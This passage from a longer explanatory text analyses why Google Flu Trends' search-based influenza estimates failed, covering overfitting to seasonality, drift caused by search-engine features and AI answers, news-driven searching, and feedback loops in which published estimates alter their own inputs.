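Cook and colleagues recalled that the original model's correlations were about as high in the held-out season as in the seasons used for fitting, "which suggested that we were not over-fitting." It was reasonable to conclude that the correlations were not due to chance, but the held-out season could not show whether the model was tracking flu or only the winter season.

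A simple equation shows the difficulty. Suppose that searches depend on both the amount of flu, F, and the winter season, W:

searches = a·F + b·W

If F and W rise and fall together in every year of data, searches are close to (a + b)·F. A model with a large a and a small b fits just as well as one with a small a and a large b, and data from another winter won't show which is right. In May 2009, F was rising while W was falling, so the estimate depended on a and b separately for the first time.

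Google also had no regional ILI figures for weeks outside the flu season, because CDC had not published any. It therefore left those weeks out of the fitting and could not check the model against them in the test. The model still produced estimates for those weeks, which Ginsberg and colleagues called "unvalidated". GFT's estimates for the summer of 2009 thus came from a model that no one had checked against summer data.

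Other common ways of holding out data are weaker still. Bodnar and Salathé collected about 239 million tweets from 34 weeks of the 2011–12 flu season and used word counts to estimate ILI. They also built the same models from tweets containing words such as "zombie" and "undead", and from 1,000 random wave-shaped curves unrelated to Twitter. They split the weeks at random into ten groups and estimated ILI in each group from the other nine. With one type of model, the average correlation was 0.76 for tweets about flu, 0.74 for tweets about zombies and 0.88 for the random curves.

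The random curves probably did so well because most left-out weeks had neighbours in the training data, and a smooth curve through those neighbours passes close to the missing values. Leaving out a whole region lowered the correlation to 0.45 for flu tweets and 0.71 for random curves, but it didn't solve the problem, because a curve fitted to nine regions also fits a tenth that follows the same season. GFT's test on a later season was stricter than either of these, but that season still had the usual shape.

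### Choosing a test that can fail

In machine learning, a shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with the task. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes shortcuts in reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems. The models were supposed to judge answers from both images and text, but they learned patterns in the text alone. These patterns worked well on test data that resembled the training data but poorly on other data.

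Testing on data from another source may not expose a shortcut, because the new data may contain it too. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this problem in language models that find the answer to a question in a passage of text. One known shortcut is to choose words that appear near the question's words in the passage. The researchers ranked the models by how much their accuracy dropped when such shortcuts stopped working. They then compared this ranking with the one given by ordinary test scores, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

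Held-out questions from the training dataset scored 0.70, while two datasets that other researchers had used as tougher, independent tests scored only 0.25 and 0.09. When Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on the supposedly independent datasets, those models learned the same kinds of shortcut. The test therefore has to include cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because using data from a different source is not enough.

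Google could have run some tests of that kind before 2009. It could have held out the early flu season of 2003–04 instead of the most recent one. It could have checked whether GFT's estimates followed the part of each season that the calendar didn't predict, as Hansen and colleagues later did when choosing queries. It could also have checked how much better GFT performed than a model built from basketball and spring holidays.

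These tests could have shown how much of GFT's 0.97 correlation came from matching flu's usual season, and so how far to trust its estimates when flu arrived in May. The logs contained no pandemic, so the tests could not have shown how people search during one.

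## Drift: when the link between behaviour and illness changes

A model that uses sensible queries and passes a fair test can still go wrong later if people start to search differently or the search engine changes. Drift is a change over time in the relation between a proxy and what it stands for. It differs from overfitting, where the relation never held outside the data used to fit the model.

GFT was very vulnerable to drift because Google fitted an equation once and then applied it to new searches for years, while its engineers kept changing the search engine those searches came from.

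### What can change

When more people catch flu, searches rise and the estimate should rise with them. That is a change in the illness, and the model is working. To see what else can change, it helps to split the data behind GFT's equation into two parts:

P(Q, ILI) = P(Q) × P(ILI | Q)

Q is the share of searches that match the model's queries. P(Q) describes how often each value of Q occurs, and P(ILI | Q) describes how likely each ILI percentage is at a given value of Q. In a severe season, high values of Q become more common, so P(Q) changes. If each value of Q still goes with the same amount of illness, the equation remains correct. Machine-learning researchers call a change in P(Q) alone covariate shift. If ill people begin to search twice as often, a given Q goes with less illness than before, and the equation gives wrong answers in both quiet and busy weeks. This change in P(ILI |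 Q) is drift, which they call concept drift.

Covariate shift does harm only when it brings conditions for which the model was already wrong. The spring of 2009 was partly such a case, because the original GFT had been fitted to data in which flu coincided with winter. Cook and colleagues also suspected that people had changed how they searched, which would be drift. GFT's estimates alone cannot show how much covariate shift and drift each contributed.

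A program can detect covariate shift from the searches alone, by comparing this week's with those of past years. But drift can leave Q well within its usual range, so the program needs reference data to detect it.

In the invented example used earlier to illustrate GFT's equation, a Q of 0.4% gave an ILI percentage of 3.0%. Suppose a new feature on the results page leads people to make 50% more flu searches, while illness stays the same. Q rises to 0.6%, and GFT overestimates the ILI percentage at 4.3%. To double the estimate, the feature would have to multiply flu searches by about 2.2.

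The link can also change because the reference data change. CDC widened its definition of ILI in the 2021–22 season, so the same outbreak can now produce a higher ILI percentage than before. COVID-19 figures changed far more. *Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) used US searches to estimate COVID-19 cases, but its study period ended in May 2023. After the official end of the emergency, the way cases were collected and reported changed so much that training a model became very difficult. Home tests had already begun to replace laboratory tests, and nobody systematically recorded negative home results. A gap between the estimate and the official count may then reflect a fault in the count.

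### Two years of high estimates

GFT's clearest case of drift began in 2011. The 2014 critique of GFT as a winter detector also compared its estimates with CDC's figures from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. GFT's estimates were too high in 100 of those 108 weeks. They overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and reached more than double CDC's figure the following season.

Each week's error also helped to predict the next week's, and the errors varied with the time of year. Random errors would have fallen on both sides of the truth and shown no such pattern. Because the errors persisted, the 100 weeks are closer to one long failure than to 100 separate ones, as would be expected after a lasting change in the link between behaviour and illness. Google could have used recent errors to correct the next estimate, which is a form of recalibration.

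Overfitting explains this record less well. The same model underestimated the excess illness of autumn 2009 and later overestimated ordinary winters. If an equation tuned to the pandemic had suited ordinary winters badly from the start, the run of high estimates should have begun in 2010–11. Heavy press coverage of flu in 2012–13, the usual explanation at the time, cannot account for an error that began more than a year earlier.

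### What Google had changed

The critique favoured algorithm dynamics as the explanation. A platform's engineers change the service, users adapt to it, and both changes alter the behavioural data that the platform records.

In June 2011, Google announced that it would suggest further searches alongside its results. According to the critique, someone who searched for general information about flu might now get a suggestion to search for treatments. In February 2012, Google began to respond to symptom searches with a list of possibly related conditions, which software compiled from pages across the web. Zeiger, the company's chief health strategist, announced the feature in *Improving health searches, because your health matters* (2012) and wrote that people who searched for symptoms often searched for a related condition next. The feature reduced that second search to a click. Later that month,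 Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) listed 40 changes to the search engine, including a new data source for related searches.

Features like these can increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Someone with a fever and a cough who would have searched once may now search again, this time for the disease by name. Suggestions also make wording more uniform. GFT counted exact strings, so if people phrased the same question in a dozen ways, most of their searches might match nothing in the model. If they all use the same suggested wording instead, and the model includes it, Q rises.

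To show how fast the search engine was changing, the critique also cited the 86 changes Google announced for June and July 2012. The list is weak evidence about flu. Many of the entries in Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) for those two months describe better answers about sports, weather, arithmetic and film times, and many others describe changes to how results are ranked. None mentions flu or health. Five concern autocomplete or suggested searches, but one of these was for Japanese and another extended an existing feature beyond the English version of google.com.

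The other changes could still have affected GFT by changing the total number of searches, because Q is flu searches divided by all searches. A better weather answer, for example, might save people a second weather search and so raise flu's share slightly. But total searches would have had to fall by half to double Q this way.

GFT's run of high estimates began two months after Google announced suggested searches, but six months before it announced the lists of conditions and almost a year before the 86 changes. Of these, only the suggested searches could have started the run, though the later features may have made it worse.

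The critique's most direct evidence, from the Google Correlate tool, was that searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked GFT's errors. The new features would have encouraged these searches, but worried people also make them unprompted. Outside researchers could not separate the two explanations, partly because Google had never published the full list of queries in the model. Google could have compared flu searches by users who saw the suggestions with those by users who did not. Without such a test, the evidence that Google's features caused the drift in GFT is circumstantial, though the evidence for the drift itself is strong.

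### A new sample of the same searches

A platform can also change its data on past searches. Google Health Trends, an interface for approved researchers, calculates search figures from a random sample of searches. In 2022, Google told the interface's users by e-mail that it would switch to "a more comprehensive sample". It made the switch on 18 July and applied it to all data since 1 January of that year.

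Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, was able to measure the effect by chance, having downloaded data for another project in June, before the change. Myburgh downloaded the same series again four days after the change. The data were weekly figures for 421 search topics in 30 countries, from January 2019 to May 2022.

The median correlation between the old and new figures was about 0.96 in each year from 2019 to 2021, but 0.26 in the first 21 weeks of 2022. An automatic test for anomalies in the differences flagged about half of the figures from those 21 weeks, but fewer than 2% of the earlier ones. The new value was higher in about three-quarters of the flagged figures from 2022. Correlations tend to be lower over 21 weeks than over a full year because the figures vary less, but this is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

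Both downloads covered the same weeks, so changes in searching or illness could not explain the difference. A model fitted to data from before 2022 would still have received higher inputs from January onwards, and would probably have produced higher estimates, even if the new sample was better. Myburgh thought the new sample might eventually improve predictions, but warned researchers not to interpret a rise after 1 January 2022 as a rise in searching. Google's documentation did not yet mention the change.

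### AI answers on the results page

In 2012, Google began to show a list of conditions to people who searched for symptoms. Today it often answers them with an AI Overview, an AI-generated summary at the top of the results page, which it introduced in 2024. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) measured the spread of these summaries by running the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so that any difference came from Google and not from its users.

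AI answered 1% of the Covid queries in 2024 and over 66% in 2025. The share for health queries in general grew much less, from 51% in 2024 to about 72%, in the seven countries that already had AI Overviews in 2024. A company's decision can therefore affect searches about one disease far more than searches about others. A system that monitors several diseases might then show one rising or falling for no medical reason.

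These percentages come from test queries. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the actual browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, compared with 67% of American queries in the 2025 test. Part of the gap is probably because people often use Google just to reach a particular website, and such searches seldom produce an Overview.

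Chapekis and colleagues also found that people ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of pages without one. They clicked on an ordinary result on 8% of pages with an Overview and 15% of pages without. If an Overview answers a parent's question about a child's fever, the parent may never make a second search about treatment, and Q could fall with no change in illness. But the study was observational, so it cannot show that the Overviews caused people to stop, and it covered searches on all subjects, not just health. The link between Overviews and ending a session was also weaker for queries phrased as questions, which is how many people ask about symptoms.

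Google describes a change in the opposite direction. According to Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, people with AI Overviews search more often and ask longer, more complex questions. Google's *How people are using AI mode in the U.S.* reports that AI Mode, the company's conversational search, has more than one billion monthly users worldwide and that health is among its ten most common topics in the United States. The average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional one, and more than one in six uses something other than text, such as a photo.

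More searching would not necessarily help a model like GFT, which counted only exact matches to its queries. The longer a search is, the less likely two people are to word it identically. As people moved from typing "flu symptoms" to fully describing how they felt, the model's queries would make up a smaller share of searches, even while total searches grew.

AI Mode and AI Overviews also run their own searches to find material for an answer. According to Google's documentation, Google Trends, the company's public tool for search data, excludes these and other searches made by Google's own products. If Trends counted the AI searches, one person's question could appear in the data as several.

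Other automated searches may remain. Google says that it filters out the vast majority of irregular activity but sometimes leaves such searches in on purpose, because removing them would reveal to their senders that Google had identified them. Google describes these cases as very rare on the current page, but did not do so in an earlier version. The stated exclusion also covers only Google's own products. If another company's AI agent searches Google on someone's behalf, that search is kept out of the data only if the general filter catches it.

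People's own questions to AI Mode also seem to be missing from the public data, since, according to Google's report, Trends data from AI Mode are not publicly available. Someone who would once have searched Google for "flu symptoms" but now describes a fever to AI Mode is probably no longer counted.

### Questions that go to chatbots

Many people now take health questions to a chatbot instead. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that 32% of about 8,000 US adults in a December 2025 survey by Rock Health, a digital health investor, had used a chatbot for health information, twice the previous year's share. Of those users, 56% had looked into symptoms.

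In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in January 2026. Nearly one in five dealt with personal symptoms or conditions, and questions about symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. About one in seven of the conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or a parent. The software could often tell whom a conversation was about, which a query like "flu symptoms" does not reveal, so chatbot records might one day make a better proxy than searches. But a single month of data cannot show whether these conversations replaced searches or added to them.

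Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, addressed that question for searches on all subjects, using the desktop browsing records of 45,386 US households from October 2024 to July 2025. They first compared households that had started using ChatGPT with households that started later. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly when a household started, but by weeks 20 to 30 had fallen by about 39% of their previous average. A 2025 study summarised in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) had estimated the reduction at roughly 20%.

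However, households choose when to start using a chatbot, and whatever prompts them may also change how much they search. Shi and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison around 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Households that gained access used ChatGPT more. Their conventional searches did not detectably change overall, but fell by about 36% among households that had searched little beforehand. ChatGPT has grown a great deal since then. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2026 OpenAI report that its search volume had reached one-fifth of Google's.

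If every subject lost the same fraction of its searches, a model like GFT would be unaffected, because Q is a share and would stay the same. But the model would underestimate flu if flu questions moved to chatbots faster than other questions did. Suppose that 10% of all searches have moved, but 30% of flu searches have. Q is then 0.7/0.9, or 78%, of what it would have been, and the equation gives an estimate of 2.4% when the true figure is 3.0%. GFT had the opposite error between 2011 and 2013, when it overestimated the severity of flu seasons.

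### Whether search data still follow illness

This is possible but has not yet been shown. The studies of AI Overviews and chatbots measured how people use them, but did not compare any disease estimate with the true level. Myburgh showed that Google's new sample altered the search data, but did not test a disease estimate either. Only the features of 2011 and 2012 have been linked to errors in a working system, and the evidence for that link is circumstantial.

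Search data were still useful in the winter of 2023/24. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* compared searches in England that winter with a study's estimates of how many people in the community were developing symptoms. These estimates are a better benchmark than clinic data because they do not depend on who decides to see a doctor. The two series agreed on the timing, shape and number of peaks, and grew at similar rates. But this was before AI Overviews reached England and before chatbots became a common source of health information. Repeating the comparison for a later winter would show whether the relation has held, but it would need community symptom data from that winter.

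## Media effects: when searches follow the news

People also search for flu because they have read about it. The media effect is the part of a behavioural signal caused by news coverage rather than illness. It can appear within a day and fade within a week without any change to the search engine.

### One signal with two causes

The simplest model of the effect is

searches = a × illness + b × coverage

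If each unit of illness adds *a* searches and each unit of news coverage adds *b*, then knowing both numbers would let one subtract the searches due to coverage and divide the rest by *a* to get the level of illness. Estimating *a* and *b* requires past weeks in which illness and coverage moved separately. Such weeks are scarce because journalists write more about flu when more people have it.

Suppose that in every past season, each percentage point of ILI came with 10 newspaper stories about flu a day and 20 flu searches per 100,000 searches. Then one week there are 120 stories a day and 160 flu searches per 100,000.

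| a | b | Searches at 1% ILI, 10 stories | Searches at 4% ILI, 40 stories | Estimated ILI in the new week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 80 | 4.0% |

All three versions fit the past data perfectly, and more seasons of the same kind would not help to choose between them. GFT had no term for news coverage, so, like the version in the first row, it attributed every search to illness.

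In real data, illness and news coverage are not perfectly correlated, so a regression will estimate a and b, but imprecisely. If their correlation is 0.95, the standard error of a is about three times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At 0.99, it is about seven times as large.

### When the news and the virus parted

During the 2009 flu pandemic, news coverage and cases peaked at different times. In a 2021 version of their study, Mesquita and colleagues compared US searches for "flu" with news reports and confirmed cases from March 2009 to March 2010. News coverage peaked in the last week of April. Cases reached a first peak at the end of June and a much higher one in October and November, when both coverage and searches had fallen a long way. Searches had a correlation of 0.85 with news coverage and 0.27 with cases. For "Covid-19" searches in Spain between February and November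 2020, the correlations were 0.44 with news coverage and −0.03 with cases.

In Egypt, searches first overstated and later understated the spread of flu. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Research of the Correlation between the H1N1 Morbidity Data and Google Trends*, found that Egyptians' searches for the flu drug Tamiflu first peaked at the end of April 2009, when the country had hardly any cases. Infections rose rapidly at the start of 2011, but by then the eight queries in their model were too rare for Google Trends to measure properly. They suggested that people had lost interest and already knew the symptoms. If so, subtracting a media effect would not have corrected the 2011 estimate, because ill people had stopped searching too.

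Google's evaluation of GFT in 2009 left out the hardest part of this problem, the two weeks of intense news coverage that Cook and colleagues labelled the "erratic period". That is reasonable for a study of how well searches normally track illness, but a live system can't skip those weeks. A new virus had just appeared, and health officials needed a good estimate then more than at almost any other time that year.

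The reference data may have been affected too. Olson and colleagues report that visits for ILI jumped across much of the country as soon as the outbreak in Queens, New York, became known, although many regions had no substantial spring wave. Some of those patients probably went to the doctor because of the news. A model fitted to visit counts like these can match them well and still overestimate illness, because news coverage raised both searches and visits.

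### The winter of 2012–13

GFT's largest overestimate came in a season when flu arrived early and was moderately severe. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives Google's account of the error and lists GFT's estimates for the worst weeks alongside those that two alternative models would have produced. One was the existing model retrained on data from 2003 to 2012. The other used ElasticNet, a form of regression that weights each query separately and shrinks the weights of unhelpful queries towards zero.

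| Week starting | CDC | GFT | GFT ÷ CDC | Retrained | ElasticNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 1.3 | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| 30 December | 4.65% | 8.62% | 1.9 | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 2.3 | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 January | 4.52% | 10.56% | 2.3 | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 January | 4.22% | 9.41% | 2.2 | 7.44% | 5.39% |

GFT's estimate kept rising for three weeks after CDC's figure had begun to fall. Part of that delay is due to the Christmas drop in total doctor visits, which made CDC's ILI percentage peak early. The drop affected the timing much more than the size of GFT's error, which reached 6 percentage points.

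Copeland and colleagues concluded, plausibly, that worried people had reacted to heavy news coverage. To guard against such effects, GFT had "spike detectors" that compared the latest count for each query with its past variation and removed sudden surges. Google's engineers had built them for short surges because they had known since 2008 that most surges caused by news lasted three to seven days. But in 2012–13, search volume stayed high all season. eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches* quotes the company as saying that in early 2013 it saw more flu-related searches in the United States "than ever before".

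### The dispute over the cause

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, called this explanation tenuous. They had three main objections.

The first concerned how to measure the error. Google had used percentage points, which made the errors before the winter of 2012–13 look small. The largest was 1.13 points, in the first week of 2012. But CDC's figure for that week was 1.74%, so GFT was already about 65% too high. Lazer and colleagues therefore argued that the problem had begun well before the heavy news coverage.

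They also questioned Google's evidence, a chart of news volume against GFT's errors. The chart's title gave the period as 2004 to 2013, but the line for news seemed to start only in 2010, so it left out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Google did not release the news data or explain how it had collected them.

Finally, Lazer and colleagues thought it unlikely that coverage in 2012–13 had exceeded coverage in those two earlier scares, when the 2009 version of GFT had performed relatively well. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Google built that version in September 2009 from data that covered the bird flu scare and the first months of the pandemic. Its good estimates for those periods were mostly a fit to known results, and queries that had surged with the news but not with illness would have scored badly when Google chose which ones to include.

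The 2009 update may have made GFT more sensitive to ordinary flu news. Cook and colleagues report that 14% of the queries in the original model contained the word "flu", and that these made up 2% of its search volume. In the updated model, 72% of queries contained the word, and they made up 38% of the volume. A newspaper story about a bad flu season is more likely to prompt a search containing "flu" than a search for bronchitis. The update that helped GFT follow the pandemic could therefore have contributed to its overestimates three years later.

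If GFT had been 65% too high in the week of 13 January 2013, as it was a year earlier, it would have estimated 7.4%. That is 2.9 points above CDC's figure, or nearly half of the actual error. The other 3.1 points would then be new that winter. Google's retrained model, whose training data included the 2011–12 season, removed 2.4 points of the error in the same week. These rough figures are compatible with a long-running fault that accounts for somewhat less than half of the error, though one week's ratio is a shaky basis for the comparison.

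The timing of the season's start also supports Lazer and colleagues. According to Olson and colleagues, GFT crossed its epidemic threshold eight weeks before CDC's data did in both 2011–12 and 2012–13. The 2012–13 crossing was in late September, so the headlines of January 2013 came too late to explain either one.

So news coverage alone does not explain the two years of high estimates. The drift described earlier, possibly caused by Google's changes to its search engine, better explains how they began. But the ratio of GFT's estimate to CDC's figure rose from 1.3 to 2.3 in two weeks, which a burst of worried searching explains and drift that had been building since 2011 does not. New York State declared a public health emergency over flu on 12 January, near the peak of the estimates. Most likely, coverage greatly enlarged an existing error.

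ElasticNet removed 78% of the error in the worst week, and Copeland and colleagues describe the use of news data as a separate improvement. This shows that much of the error depended on which queries Google had chosen and how it had combined them. The media explanation could still be right, because ElasticNet may have given less weight to the queries that worried people used.

### Searching because others are searching

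Ormerod, Nyman and Bentley (2014), in *Nowcasting economic and social data*, tried to separate the motives for searching without any news data, using only the shape of the rise and fall in searches. They used the Bass diffusion model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe how new products spread. In this model, the chance that someone who has not yet searched will do so now is

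p + q × (share of eventual searchers who have already searched)

The coefficient p stands for independent searching and q for social influence. A large p gives a rapid rise and a slow decline, while a large q gives a more symmetrical hump.

They fitted the model to two episodes each from the United States, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, one in which GFT had greatly overestimated flu and one in which it had been accurate. In all four countries, p was larger and q smaller in the accurate episode. They concluded that search data become unreliable when people search because others do.

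The result is consistent, but it rests on only eight curves, which Ormerod and colleagues picked by looking at charts. They report which coefficient was larger but not the values. The American episode they treat as accurate is the 2011–12 season, when GFT's estimates were up to 65% too high. The method is also open to question because flu itself spreads from person to person, so new cases can rise and fall in the same symmetrical hump even if every patient searches independently. In marketing research, p usually includes the effect of advertising and the mass media, since these reach people directly. A wave of news stories could therefore raise p, the coefficient that the researchers associate with accurate estimates.

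### Flu and loss of smell in the Covid-19 pandemic

Cai and Sousa-Pinto (2022), in *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*, used flu searches from the previous four years to forecast searches after the first confirmed US case of Covid-19, on 21 January 2020. Actual flu searches were above the forecast's upper limit in six of the first 13 weeks. In the same six weeks, searches for symptoms that the two diseases share were also outside their forecast range.

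They also compared the year after that first case with the year before. The rank correlation between flu searches and CDC's ILI percentages fell from 0.90 to 0.64, while the correlation with flu coverage in the news hardly changed, at 0.71 and 0.75. This pattern is consistent with a media effect, but the fall has other possible causes. Very little influenza circulated in the United States after the spring of 2020. Many of the patients doctors counted as having ILI must have had Covid-19, and people with a fever had good reason to search for that instead of flu.

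Loss of smell is a clearer case because the public learned of the symptom at a known time. On 16 March 2020, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published an interview in which the virologist Hendrik Streeck described loss of smell and taste as symptoms of Covid-19, and media around the world repeated the claim. *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data* (Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues, 2020) examined searches in 17 countries. In 15 of them, searches for loss of smell began to rise in the week of the interview or the week after, although the countries were at very different stages of the epidemic. In the other two, Italy and Switzerland, the rise came earlier.

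Before the interview, searches contained some information about the disease. From each country's first case to 15 March, the correlation between new cases and searches for loss of smell or taste was 0.80 in Italy, 0.74 in the United Kingdom, 0.57 in Spain and 0.55 in France. In Germany, the United States, Portugal and Brazil it was zero or negative. Apart from the United Kingdom, the countries with positive correlations were those the virus had already hit hard. Two series that both rise for a few weeks will correlate whatever the cause, so these figures are only suggestive. But they fit the simple model, in which searches can follow illness when it is widespread and there is not yet much coverage.

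*Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches* (Asseo, Fierro and colleagues, 2020) compared places within a country instead. National news reaches every region in the same week, so it should not affect which regions search most. In the week of 11 to 17 March, the correlation between smell-loss searches and new cases across Italian regions was 0.97. Across US states in the first week of April, it was 0.74. In the other three weeks examined for each country, the correlations were low or very uncertain. Searches also missed the second American surge, which began in mid-June and peaked on 17 July. The news cannot be the only reason for these failures. By then, many people must have learned what losing their sense of smell meant and had no need to look it up.

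Over the whole period, smell-loss searches correlated with digital news more strongly in the United States (0.50) than in Italy (0.17). Italy already had about 30,000 cases when the first reports of smell loss appeared, compared with about 4,300 in the United States, so more Italians had the symptom before they could read about it.

A more demanding test is whether adding search data to past case counts improves predictions of future cases. Statisticians call this Granger causality, though it concerns prediction rather than cause. Sato, Mano and colleagues (2021), in *Need of care in interpreting Google Trends-based COVID-19 infodemiological study results*, applied it to dozens of symptom queries in Japan and eight English-speaking countries. "Loss of smell", or its Japanese equivalent, was the only query to pass in all nine. When they also included the number of Japanese news items that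 mentioned the symptom, searches no longer significantly improved the predictions (p = 0.26).

Sato and colleagues took this as a sign that media coverage had confounded the relationship. It may have, but when searches and coverage rise and fall together, adjusting for coverage leaves little variation in searches to test. A real signal from patients could therefore fail the same check. The researchers had enough news data to run this check only in Japan.

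### Subtracting the news

Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, nevertheless tried to estimate the media effect and remove it. They first built a daily score from searches for 19 symptoms, weighting each by how common it was among early British patients, and added searches for the disease by name. They assumed that the score was the sum of searches by infected people and searches by concerned people. The correction then worked as follows:

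1. Fit a model to the past 56 days that predicts each day's score from the scores of the two days before.
2. Fit a second model that also uses the share of news articles about Covid-19 on the same day and the two days before.
3. Predict the next day's score with both, and divide the second model's error by the first's.
4. If the ratio is below 1, treat it as the share of searches that came from infected people. Otherwise, leave the score alone.

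For example, if the error is 0.010 without the news and 0.008 with it, the ratio is 0.8, so the method keeps 80% of the score and discards 20% as concern. The researchers also smoothed the ratio over a week.

Across eight countries, correcting for news coverage lowered the search score by an average of 16.4% in the two weeks on either side of its peak, and by 3.3% at other times. In England, the correction raised the score's correlation with the share of positive swabs from 0.816 to 0.855. The swabs came from a testing scheme run through family doctors, which included many patients without Covid-19 symptoms. The correction also shortened the apparent lead of searches over confirmed cases by 1.7 days, to 16.7 days. Some of the original lead presumably came from people who were worried before the virus reached them.

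This is a modest gain from one country's first wave, and the method assumes that forecast errors can be converted into shares of searchers. The ratio measures how much the news helps to predict tomorrow's searches, not how many searches the news caused. If half of all searches come from worried readers but coverage is the same every day, the news adds nothing to the prediction, the ratio is 1, and the method removes none of those readers' searches. If journalists report rising case numbers, coverage can help to predict searches by people who are ill, and the method will discard some of those searches.

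Early in the pandemic, Lampos and colleagues did not have years of reliable case data to fit a model to. They also tried training a model on Italy's confirmed cases and transferring it to England by matching Italian symptom queries with English ones. The transferred model's estimates had a correlation of 0.954 with the swab results, without any explicit correction for news. Training on even imperfect case data from another country may therefore have filtered out searches driven by concern better than using news data did.

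Mesquita and colleagues dealt with the problem by choosing different queries. They sorted 49 flu-related search terms into three groups by how their search volume rose and fell during the 2009 pandemic. One group had a correlation of 0.78 with cases and 0.60 with the news, while another had a correlation of 0.16 with cases and 0.83 with the news. The meaning of a term did not reliably predict its group. "Flu treatment" was in the group that tracked cases more closely, and "oseltamivir", the generic name of Tamiflu, was in the one that tracked the news, perhaps because journalists name the drug and patients don't remember it.

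The researchers then used each group to estimate seasonal flu from 2014 to 2019, well after the period used for sorting. With a linear model, the first group accounted for 83% of the variation in cases, and all 49 terms together accounted for 72%. But the group that had followed the news accounted for 76%, so part of the improvement came from using fewer terms. The gain looked much larger for the second wave of Covid-19 in Spain, at 96% against 46%. That test was less independent because the researchers had sorted the terms with data up to September 2020, which overlapped with the wave that began in June.

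For Google's own correction, Copeland and colleagues proposed reducing the influence of certain queries when a measure of flu news coverage was high, and switching to ElasticNet. Lazer and colleagues understood the 2013–14 model to include both changes, although eWeek's report of the announcement describes a refit to the previous season's peak. In the weeks with estimates from both models, the new model's were about 12% lower than the old model's, but its peak for the season was still about 30% above CDC's. Lazer and colleagues could not tell whether the new model separated illness from concern any better or simply produced lower numbers.

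They also warned that dampening might fail when flu and coverage were both high. In the invented example at the start of this section, suppose illness had caused all 160 searches, so that ILI was 8%. A correction using the values in the last row of the table would report 4%, and officials would see half the true level during a severe epidemic.

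## Feedback and manipulation: when guidance alters its own evidence

A system that publishes flu estimates can change the searches its next estimate relies on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's example, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The framework covers changes in a model's inputs as well as in the outcome, so it also applies when a flu estimate prompts healthy people to search for flu.

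The media effect starts with outside news, whereas this feedback starts with the system's own output. The two overlap when journalists report an estimate and their readers then search. But because the operator knows what guidance the system issued, when and to whom, the operator could withhold guidance from some regions at random and measure the difference in searches, which nobody can do with national news.

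### An estimate that raises the next one

Suppose the true level of illness stays at 4% and the first estimate is correct. Each week the system sends residents its estimate, and some of them search because they are worried. Their searches add a fraction g of this week's estimate to next week's signal:

next estimate = true illness + g × current estimate

| g | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Eventual level |
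|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4% | 5% | 5.25% | 5.31% | 5.33% | 5.33% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 6% | 7% | 7.5% | 7.75% | 8% |
| 1 | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% | No limit |

The estimate E stops changing when E = 4 + gE, which gives E = 4/(1 − g). If g is 1 or more, there is no such level, and the estimate would rise until there was no one left who could become worried. The loop also makes the estimate lag behind the end of an outbreak. If g = 0.5 and the estimate has settled at 8% when illness suddenly drops to zero, the next three estimates are 4%, 2% and 1%.

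Perdomo and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for a biased coin whose odds depend on the forecast. Their forecast settles at μ/(1 − ε), where μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The forecast is then correct because it has changed the coin's odds. In the flu example, however, the illness rate stays at 4%, so an estimate of 8% is wrong even though it fits the searches perfectly.

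The values of g are invented. For GFT, g was probably small, since the chart reached only people who visited the site or read about it. It would presumably be larger for a system that texted every resident.

Retraining can correct this loop if the reference data are independent of the guidance. When g is 0.5, clinics report 4% while the signal stands at 8%, so a retrained model halves its estimates. Lower estimates worry fewer people, so the signal falls and the estimate settles at 2.7%, which is too low. Further rounds of retraining give 4.8%, then 3.6%, and gradually approach 4%. If g were 1 or more, the corrections would never converge.

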